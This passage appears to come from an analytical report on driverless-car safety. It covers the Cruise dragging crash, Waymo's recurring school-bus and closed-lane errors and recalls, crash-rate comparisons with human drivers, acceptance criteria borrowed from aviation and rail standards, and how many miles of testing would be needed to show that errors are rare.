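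Unlike in Tempe, unstable labels did little harm here after the impact. Tracking and classification of the woman became intermittent once the Nissan hit her, but Cruise's collision response treated any object as a vulnerable person unless it was a motor vehicle or similarly large. Exponent therefore concludes that the label did not contribute to the pull-over. The response was still vulnerable to errors in an object's position.

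The collision response relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so the two were likely to fail together. An analyst might still have counted the response as a separate layer of protection with its own small probability of failing. The wheel-speed check worked because it used a different source of information, although it registered the person only as a fault in the car.

Human supervisors could not have intervened in time, because the car moved off almost as soon as it stopped. Quinn Emanuel cites interview notes in which one remote operator recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

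### What Cruise did next

The following day, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether the fleet should stop running until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify a halt, given the cars' overall driving record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The sequence was unusual, but the faulty response required only a person low on the ground in front of the car, which could happen in other ways.

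Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles described the defect in those broader terms. According to NHTSA, the company said on 7 November that its cars might try to pull over when they should stay put, and that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because the company had not told state officials about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intentional deception and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

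Both investigations were narrow in scope. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their work. Neither firm therefore asked whether Cruise's hazard analysis had ever considered a person trapped under a car, or what evidence had justified pulling over after a collision. Those are the questions a reviewer of Cruise's safety case would most want answered. Cruise created a chief safety officer post after the crash.

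### When the object is right and the meaning is wrong

Other accidents have much less detailed public records, but in several the system seems to have detected the relevant objects and misinterpreted them.

In late 2023 two Waymo cars collided with a pickup truck that was being towed. In a statement published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo said that its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck were persistently out of line. Presumably the software expected the pickup to go in the direction it was facing rather than follow the tow truck. As in Tempe, the software gave more weight to an assumption about how a type of object normally moves than to evidence of how this one was moving.

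An instruction is harder to represent than a direction of travel. Waymo issued one of its November 2026 recalls after the collision, mentioned earlier, in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals and says Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

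These accounts do not explain how the software stored the officer's order. The software may have dropped the order when the officer disappeared from view, much as Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions when her label changed. Or it may have kept the order but given more weight to something else, such as a green light, which would make it partly a planning error. The two faults would need different fixes and tests. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a related defect in which Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then moved off while the buses' lights were still flashing.

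In July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). Smoke can reflect laser pulses as a solid object would, which can make a car detect a phantom object, and it can hide real objects behind it. It may also mean that there is a fire nearby, with hoses across the road and people on foot, so driving through it could be unsafe even if the car correctly classifies the smoke itself as harmless.

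In the best-known case outside road transport, an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea seized a technician who had come to inspect it and crushed him against a conveyor belt in November 2023. The Yonhap news agency reported that the robot had misidentified him as a box of vegetables. But police described it to the Associated Press as a simple machine that lifts boxes onto pallets, and one officer said the man had approached it holding a box, which had probably triggered the arm. If so, the sensor correctly detected a box and there was no misclassification. The machine could not represent the person carrying the box, so its safety depended on keeping people out of reach while it was switched on. Police were still investigating whether the machine was defective and whether human error had contributed.

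## Can a fleet have a good crash record and keep misreading the same situations?

Waymo runs the best-documented fleet of driverless cars. It is the only US operator that publishes its full driverless mileage, and federal rules require it to report crashes and to file a public notice when it recalls software over a safety defect. Its records for 2025 and 2026 show a very low crash rate and errors that recurred after the company announced fixes.

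### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of about 58), and 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any injury (roughly 180 instead of about 1,020). The reduction is large for pedestrians, with 7 injury crashes against an expected 93, and smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169.

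Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must send to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious-injury crashes, so human drivers probably look slightly better than they are. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

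The method leaves out most of the information needed to understand misreadings. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. A robotaxi that passes a school bus while children are getting off, or drives the length of a closed lane without hitting anything, adds miles but no crashes, so it slightly improves the rate. The crash categories, such as "intersection" and "single vehicle", describe how vehicles collided, not what the software misread. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so it cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they entered closed lanes.

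Outside researchers have reached a similar result for ordinary streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers started with 977 incidents that operators of automated cars had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. After reading the remaining 736 accounts, they judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22 per cent of the crashes to the police.

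Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

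The researchers acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. Their agreement with Waymo's figures is still reassuring because the two teams counted so differently. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own vehicles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Teoh and colleagues count 0.28 for Waymo's vehicles, against a human benchmark of 1.49. Both comparisons give a reduction of just over 80 per cent.

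The IIHS data end in December 2024, before any of the errors described below, and they exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo likewise treats the crash comparison as a check after the fact, and uses its safety case to argue that a release is safe enough.

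### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in the recall notice it filed with NHTSA that December. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions connected with the defect.

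This comes close to a context misreading. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield, but the software then misjudged what the other vehicle was waiting for. The error was potentially severe. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that, according to the district, one car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

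Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another violation on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo car coming towards a school bus in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

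The November fix could have worked as Waymo described and still not prevented that violation. It stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way, whereas in January a person gave the car a wrong answer about the scene. A safety case that relied on remote assistants to resolve doubtful scenes would need evidence about how often the assistants are wrong.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the school bus incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), but it has not published the total. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It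 Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix shows that the fix did not end the problem, but not how much it helped. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, while the period after it included about nine months of school. At a constant rate, more than four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix, and a growing fleet would raise that share. A share of 55 per cent would therefore suggest that the fix had prevented many violations, and a share of 95 per cent that it had prevented few or none. NHTSA reported only a "majority", which could mean either.

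### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones or closed lanes at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The spring figures come from the company's June recall notice to NHTSA, which covered 3,871 vehicles, and the autumn figures come from Rivers's report on the November notice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them |
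| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 to 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven incidents in closed lanes, three of them on the last day | Left all freeways after California's ban and filed a second recall |

Between 6 and 13 of the 13 spring entries involved perception errors. Waymo says in the notice that the six cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. It attributes the seven Bay Area entries to a failure to recognise the zone, wrong priorities or both, without saying which applied to which car.

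The right fix depends on this distinction. If the planner steers between the cones because it treats a fast vehicle behind the car as the greater danger, improving cone recognition will not help.

The April measures seem to have been too narrow. They came after cars ignored signs at ramps and entered construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. In May, cars already on the freeway crossed from an open lane into the closed lane beside it through gaps between the cones. A car that stayed off closed ramps could still make that mistake.

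The June update was much broader. It made cars slow down in possible construction zones, improved their recognition of these zones, and gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and give remote assistants a larger role. Yet its cars were in closed lanes again by October. Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributed the autumn entries to unusual circumstances, without saying what they were or why the June update had not covered them.

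The update may still have reduced the rate of errors. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, whereas the 11 autumn incidents accumulated over 40 days. But Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encountered in either period. The 11 incidents could represent an improvement if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, or no improvement if they met few closures.

On 11 November, without waiting for that calculation, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The day before, by Rivers' account, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic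 with a rolling roadblock, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every city, though the order covered only California. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. The company filed the new recall on 19 November and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The ban was still in force in early December.

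Keeping the cars off freeways narrows the operational design domain, which prevents the error by removing the exposure but does not change the software's ability to read a closed lane. Waymo had used the same approach in the spring, when it restricted its service and recalled 3,791 vehicles after a car slowed for floodwater but did not stop. The flood recall is not evidence of a repeated misreading, because that car perceived the water correctly and Waymo's notice to NHTSA describes only that one event.

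### How an average can hide a repeated error

The low crash rate and the repeated errors are compatible, as some invented figures show. Suppose a fleet meets a particular situation, such as a lane closed with badly spaced cones, 10 times per million miles and mishandles it 20 per cent of the time. The error rate is

10 × 0.20 = 2 errors per million miles

Over 271.3 million miles, that comes to about 540 errors. If one error in 1,000 causes a serious-injury crash, the expected number of such crashes is

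271.3 × 2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.54

The chance that the fleet has had no serious crash from this cause is e^(−0.54), or about 58 per cent. One such crash, added to the 3 in Waymo's record, would lower the reduction compared with human drivers from 95 per cent to 93, a change few readers of the headline figure would notice.

Now suppose that human drivers mishandle the same closures only 1 per cent of the time. The fleet would be 20 times worse than people in this situation but still almost 20 times better overall. The overall crash rate would not show this weakness, because the situation is rare and most mistakes in it do no harm.

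The result depends heavily on the assumption that one error in 1,000 causes a serious crash, which is the hardest number to measure. That rate depends on whether anyone is in the closed lane. If the fleet started encountering the same closures while crews were at work, and one error in 50 caused a serious crash, the same 540 errors would cause about 11 serious crashes on average.

Growth has a similar effect. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and about 221 million in the following 18 months. If the invented fleet drove ten times as far with the error uncorrected, the expected number of crashes would rise from 0.5 to about five. The crash rate per mile would stay the same, but a mistake the developer could have found in its own logs would seriously hurt five or more people.

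### Do harmless errors count?

In response to the closed-lane recall, Waymo says that the events caused no collisions or injuries and that its cars do better than comparable human drivers. In the school bus notice, it argues more specifically that a car's systems for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions were still fully working while it passed a bus. If so, a car that misreads a bus may still brake for a child.

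That is a reasonable argument that few such errors end in a crash, and Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries supports it. But a stopped bus can hide a child until the last moment, and no detector can compensate for that. The law requires drivers to wait because they may not see the child in time.

Koopman answers arguments of this kind by saying that luck does not scale. The closed-lane incidents are too few to show that the collision rate is low. If each entry into a closed lane had a 20 per cent chance of causing a collision, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of 11 entries in a row without one. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the 11 autumn incidents rule out only collision rates above roughly 24 per cent per entry. Even if the 13 spring entries were equally harmless, including them would lower that limit only to about 12 per cent. The true rate is probably far lower, since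 the cars can brake and many closed lanes are empty, but that conclusion rests almost entirely on knowledge of how the cars and the roads work rather than on the absence of collisions.

Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people pass stopped buses illegally. Axios reports that the company believed its fix had made the cars better than human drivers in such situations. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Children are safer if robotaxis pass fewer stopped buses than the drivers they replace, even if the robotaxis sometimes get it wrong.

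The claim is plausible, but the recall notice does not include the human rates that the board reviewed. A fair test would divide violations by the number of stopped buses encountered, for both robotaxis and human drivers. Citations are a poor substitute because they depend on which buses carry cameras and which authorities issue tickets.

A single software release gave thousands of Waymo's cars the same fault within weeks, whereas a human driver who passes a bus in Austin does not make drivers in Atlanta do the same. One update can also correct all the cars. Waymo changed its whole fleet's behaviour in 12 days in November 2025, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do. Shared software is a strong argument for robotaxis when the fixes work, but a reason for concern when the same kind of error returns after two rounds of fixes, as it did with closed lanes.

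The risk to road workers could also rise while the average risk fell. The serious crashes that Waymo's cars avoid would have hurt all kinds of people on city streets, but a car in a closed lane mainly endangers road workers, who may be exposed to that danger night after night. The DMV gave the presence of construction workers, vehicles and equipment as its reason for the ban. That reason is consistent with Waymo's figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, which describes surface streets.

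Better crash statistics would not settle the dispute. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey says the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues recommend compulsory mileage reports by month and location, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. To calculate how often a fleet misreads a closed lane, researchers would also need to know how many closed lanes it encountered and what it did at each one, including those where nothing happened.

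## How rare must a dangerous misreading be?

Waymo's cars entered construction zones or closed lanes on freeways at least 24 times in eight months. Judging whether that is too many requires choosing an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that a safety case must show the system does not exceed. Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. The best known is aviation's limit of one in a billion, which applies to something quite different from misread lanes.

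### Where the existing targets come from

In the United States, the maker of a large aeroplane has to show that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable". A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, and a catastrophic one normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide from the Federal Aviation Administration, puts the limit at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed such hazards 10⁻⁷ per hour in total. Analysing every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic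 failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of once in a billion hours works only if there are few catastrophic conditions. If a driverless car had 1,000 kinds of deadly misreading and each happened once in a billion hours, a deadly misreading would happen about once in a million hours. The FAA also warns that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and it requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

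Rail engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which they will accept a given hazard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets two such rates as common design targets for electronic systems. The stricter one applies when the failure of a function could by itself cause an accident with multiple deaths. A designer who meets the target does not have to reduce the risk further. A less strict target is allowed if safeguards outside the system compensate for it.

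IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), grades individual safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A safety function might be a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC sets separate targets for functions that act rarely and for those that act often or continuously. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years. A function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80, which falls within SIL 1, would lengthen the average time between deaths to about 800 years.

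ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. It sets hardware limits in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one fault in a billion hours. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the limit is 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C.

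| Source | What the target limits | Number | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation (FAA) | Each catastrophic failure condition | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Systems and equipment on large aeroplanes |
| EU rail | Failure of a function that could lead directly to a fatal accident | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour if many people could die, 10⁻⁷ if the accident would affect very few | Electrical and electronic systems, but not purely mechanical ones or the railway as a whole |
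| IEC 61508, frequent or continuous use | Dangerous failure of one safety function | From 10⁻⁶–10⁻⁵ per hour (SIL 1) to 10⁻⁹–10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | Electrical and electronic safety systems in many industries |
| IEC 61508, rare use | Failure of one safety function when needed | From 1 in 10–100 (SIL 1) to 1 in 10,000–100,000 (SIL 4) | The same, for functions such as emergency shutdown |
| ISO 26262 | Violation of one safety goal through random hardware failure | 10⁻⁸ per hour (ASIL D), 10⁻⁷ (ASIL B and C) | Electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles |

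### Why the targets do not fit a learned classifier

These targets were not written for a neural network that works as designed but mistakes a closed lane for an open one. The ISO 26262 figure covers only random hardware failures, such as a failed memory chip. The summary of the standard's scope (ISO, 2011) excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has failed.

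The European Commission's rail regulation comes closer. It defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, which describes a misread lane closure well. But to control such failures, it relies on safety and quality processes whose rigour matches the numerical target.

Good processes prevent accidents. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44 per cent mainly to the specification and another 15 per cent to design and implementation. Engineers can reduce such errors by writing better requirements, testing against them and reviewing the design. Troubitsyna and colleagues explain that this works less well for learned models because engineers have no fault models for them. A fault model is a validated theory of what goes wrong and therefore of what to control, and engineers have these for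 conventional hardware and software. Without one for a trained network, a careful process is much weaker evidence that the network will rarely be wrong.

Aviation also relies on the development process for complex software, and demands more rigour where an error would have worse effects. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, suggested that severity could be the only measure of risk when no statistically valid failure probability is available. Developers can use severity to decide how much care to take, but not to estimate how often the finished software will misread a scene.

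*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reports that the car industry's revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 showed the need for a complementary standard on functional insufficiencies. This led to ISO 21448, which provides a method for evaluating the remaining risk. But according to Troubitsyna and colleagues, the industry still has no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable.

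A developer could count every deadly misreading as a failure and adopt 10⁻⁹ as the limit, provided the failure rate and the limit use the same units. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the engineer George Pappas contrasts the 95 or 97 per cent performance that may satisfy machine-learning researchers with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems require. There is a real gap between these figures, but its size is unclear because accuracy is a share of test cases, while the aviation target is a rate per hour.

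A misreading can also seem rare enough only because the car seldom meets the conditions for it. The FAA tells analysts that they should usually assume the aircraft is in any condition it is designed for, such as poor visibility, instead of multiplying the probability of failure by the chance of encountering that condition. In the invented cone example, the car misread one closure in 10,000, which worked out to one misreading per 10 million miles. Under the FAA's rule, the developer of a car designed for freeways would have to defend the rate of one in 10,000 closures.

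### Choosing an acceptance criterion

British safety law requires operators to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must adopt a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a week of engineering would stop cars from entering closed lanes, the developer has to do the work even if the fleet is already much safer than human drivers. The criterion doesn't set a numerical limit in advance, and the developer usually knows more than the regulator about what a fix would cost.

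Another approach is to require that a new system be no worse than the one it replaces. When the European Commission revised its rail targets, it had to check that they would at least maintain the existing level of safety. A country may require a stricter target to preserve its own level. The comparison is straightforward when a new signalling system replaces an old one on the same line. But a driverless car makes errors that human drivers rarely make, so someone must decide whether "no worse" applies to each kind of error or only to the total.

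A positive risk balance requires the new system to cause less harm overall than average human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, which is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or one death every 91 million miles. Other recent estimates give similar rates, with 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) and 1.12 for the first half in the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026).

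The rate per hour depends on speed. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, it is

1.1 × 10⁻⁸ × 30 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

or one death every 3 million hours. At 60 miles an hour the figure doubles. The rate at 30 miles an hour is 330 times aviation's 10⁻⁹, but the aviation figure applies to a single failure condition. The Concorde officials' limit for all such conditions together was 10⁻⁷, so the gap shrinks to about three. Even that comparison is rough, because one figure counts deaths and the other counts accidents that may kill hundreds of people.

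### Attentive drivers and careful ones

The average death rate includes crashes caused by people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo therefore also compares its cars with a model of a driver who is always attentive, which it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on". If impaired and distracted drivers covered 10 per cent of the miles and caused 40 per cent of the deaths, the death rate for everyone else would be 1.10 × 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.73 per 100 million miles, a third below the average of 1.10.

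Koopman proposes a stricter benchmark, a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the surroundings. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in a transport newsletter, applies the benchmarks to a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school during the morning drop-off. A Waymo car braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo argued that the crash showed the safety benefit of its software, since a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. But a careful driver might already have slowed down after seeing the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children on the pavements.

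The careful-driver benchmark is more useful for context misreadings because it covers what the car should have recognized before the emergency began. For example, a car may react faster than any human once a child appears, but have already misclassified the street as an ordinary one.

It is hard to set a requirement for how cautiously a car should drive. Professional drivers differ in how much they slow down near schools, and after a crash anyone can say the car should have been going slower. Changing Lanes concedes this but points out that the warning signs in Santa Monica were obvious before the crash. The essay proposes fixed requirements for places where danger is easy to specify in advance, such as school zones and active construction sites. It proposes full disclosure after incidents elsewhere. Regulators would state beforehand that a bad outcome does not by itself prove fault.

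### Five and a half errors in a billion

Jaynarayan Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated how accurate perception must be to match human drivers. He did the work for a group on dependable computing within the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). He started with 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of human driving, which he attributes to NHTSA data for 2020. At the 2025 death rate, that would correspond to an average speed of 50 miles an hour. He then assumed that in difficult conditions, such as city traffic, darkness or snow, a car makes 100 safety-critical decisions an hour. One such decision is whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a person. The allowed rate of false negatives, in which the system decides that a person is not a person, is

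5.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 180 million decisions. On a clear highway, with 10 critical decisions an hour, it is one in 18 million. Lala says that for most machine-learning algorithms, a false-negative rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 counts as excellent.

The calculation contains more assumptions than the division shows. In full, the allowed rate is

q = fD / (nk)

where D is human-caused deaths per hour, f the share of them due to errors of perception, n the number of critical decisions per hour, and k the chance that a false negative kills someone. Lala sets f to 1 and acknowledges that a smaller share would make the requirement stricter. He also thinks that drivers in difficult conditions really make a critical decision every few seconds. He does not discuss k, but his division implicitly sets it to 1, so that every false negative causes a death.

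| Change to Lala's assumptions | Allowed false-negative rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Perception errors cause half of the deaths | 2.75 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The car makes 1,000 critical decisions an hour | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One false negative in 1,000 causes a death | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The assumption about k matters most. It is probably also the least realistic, because the person may step aside, another sensor may detect them, or the car may be moving slowly. Lala also uses the same average death rate for easy and difficult conditions. If human drivers are more dangerous in snow at night, a car that only has to match them can be allowed more errors in those conditions.

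Lala's comparison with ordinary machine learning is also loose. Machine learning error rates usually refer to single test images, whereas a car sees a person in many frames, although it tends to miss them in many frames in a row. Even if only one false negative in 1,000 were fatal, the allowed rate would still be 18 times lower than the best rate Lala quotes. His estimate is good evidence that ordinary detection scores fall well short of what is needed, but weak evidence for 5.5 in a billion as a design target. Setting a target requires working out k for each kind of error, which is part of turning a limit on harm into requirements on perception.

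### What an average permits

Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year: 70 vehicle occupants, 28 pedestrians and 2 road workers. Driverless cars replace them and kill 40 people a year: 24 occupants, 8 pedestrians and 8 road workers. The cars achieve a positive risk balance because total deaths have fallen by 60 per cent, even though deaths among road workers have quadrupled.

Troubitsyna and colleagues consider a purely statistical average "likely to be insufficient", partly because of this problem, which they call risk transfer. One possible defence of the average is that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and so gain overall. This defence is weaker for road workers, who take on much more of the new risk than others. Waymo's published record shows no such transfer to pedestrians, as injury crashes involving them fell by more than 90 per cent,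 but it does not cover freeway work crews.

A separate limit for each group would prevent the transfer. But when only two road workers die a year, a third death could easily be chance, and an analyst who divides the population finely enough will always find some group that did worse. Regulators would therefore need to name the groups beforehand and judge the small ones partly by dangerous errors, such as entries into closed lanes, instead of waiting for deaths.

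An average also lets a developer tolerate a known defect. Suppose that over a billion miles, human drivers would cause 11 deaths and a fleet causes 2. The developer could leave in place a defect that kills another 5 people and still report 36 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. Courts do not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian just because that driver had been careful for years. Troubitsyna and colleagues therefore say that a definition of "safe enough" should also cover negligent driving and specific known hazards.

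The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. The "reasonably practicable" test has a similar effect because it requires a cheap fix even when the average risk is already low. Combining a limit on average risk with either rule would remove most of the incentive to leave a known defect unfixed, but neither rule helps with undiscovered hazards.

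### The cost of waiting

Stricter demands can lead to deaths. If a fleet is already safer than the drivers it would replace, more dangerous drivers may cover the miles it does not drive. Changing Lanes describes this as the hardest objection to dismiss. The essay also warns that if regulators demand an explanation for every incident, operators may retreat to wide, empty roads where their cars are easy to defend but of little use.

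A hypothetical fleet that would drive a billion miles a year illustrates the tradeoff. Human drivers would cause 11 deaths over that distance and the fleet would cause 5.5. If the regulator holds the fleet back for a year while the developer improves the software, it causes 4.4 deaths a year once released. The delay leads to 5.5 additional deaths and the improvement prevents 1.1 a year, so the delay takes five years to break even. If the fleet drives 10 billion miles a year once released, the delay breaks even in six months. But if the delay also sets back the fleet's growth by a year, the loss is much larger, because the benefits of every later stage arrive a year late.

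Changing Lanes replies that a car that meets the stricter standard also replaces drunk and distracted drivers, and that the objection would justify any system that beats the average, however it behaved around children. That is a good reason not to treat beating the average as sufficient, but it does not address what happens while people are still driving and the stricter car does not yet exist.

A better answer is that delaying deployment loses lives only if deployment would have saved them. Troubitsyna and colleagues point out that predictions of safety before deployment are very uncertain. A fleet that its developer expects to halve deaths might double them, and a delay that reduces this uncertainty could save lives even if the expected number of deaths does not change.

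Regulators can also restrict only part of a fleet's driving. When Waymo left the freeways after California's ban, it kept operating on ordinary streets, where its crash record is strong. People presumably made some of the lost freeway trips in human-driven cars instead. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so its published figures do not show whether this change increased or reduced deaths.

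## Can testing show that dangerous misreadings are rare enough?

The most direct way to show that a system meets its acceptance criterion is to run a long test in which nothing goes wrong. A short calculation gives the required length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. A trial could be a mile, an hour or an encounter with a closed lane. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that is 5 per cent or less, a system with a failure rate of p would probably have failed during the test. Statisticians therefore say that a clean test gives 95 per cent confidence in a rate below p. The number of trials needed is

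n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a test must run for 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving day and night would need about 86 years.

The limit in the cone example is far easier to test. Claim 2 allowed one misreading in 10,000 closures, so the cars would have to read 30,000 closures without a mistake. If the fleet misreads one closure during the test, the number needed rises to about 47,000, and with three misreadings it is about 78,000. At one closure every 1,000 miles, the cars would meet 30,000 closures in 30 million miles, which a large fleet can drive in a few months. Checking every closure against something other than the car's own log is harder. Fifty cars passing the same row of cones also do not count as fifty independent trials.

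### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research institute RAND, applies this calculation to the 2013 death, injury and crash rates for human driving in the US. The table gives the miles a driverless fleet would need to drive to support each of three kinds of claim at 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
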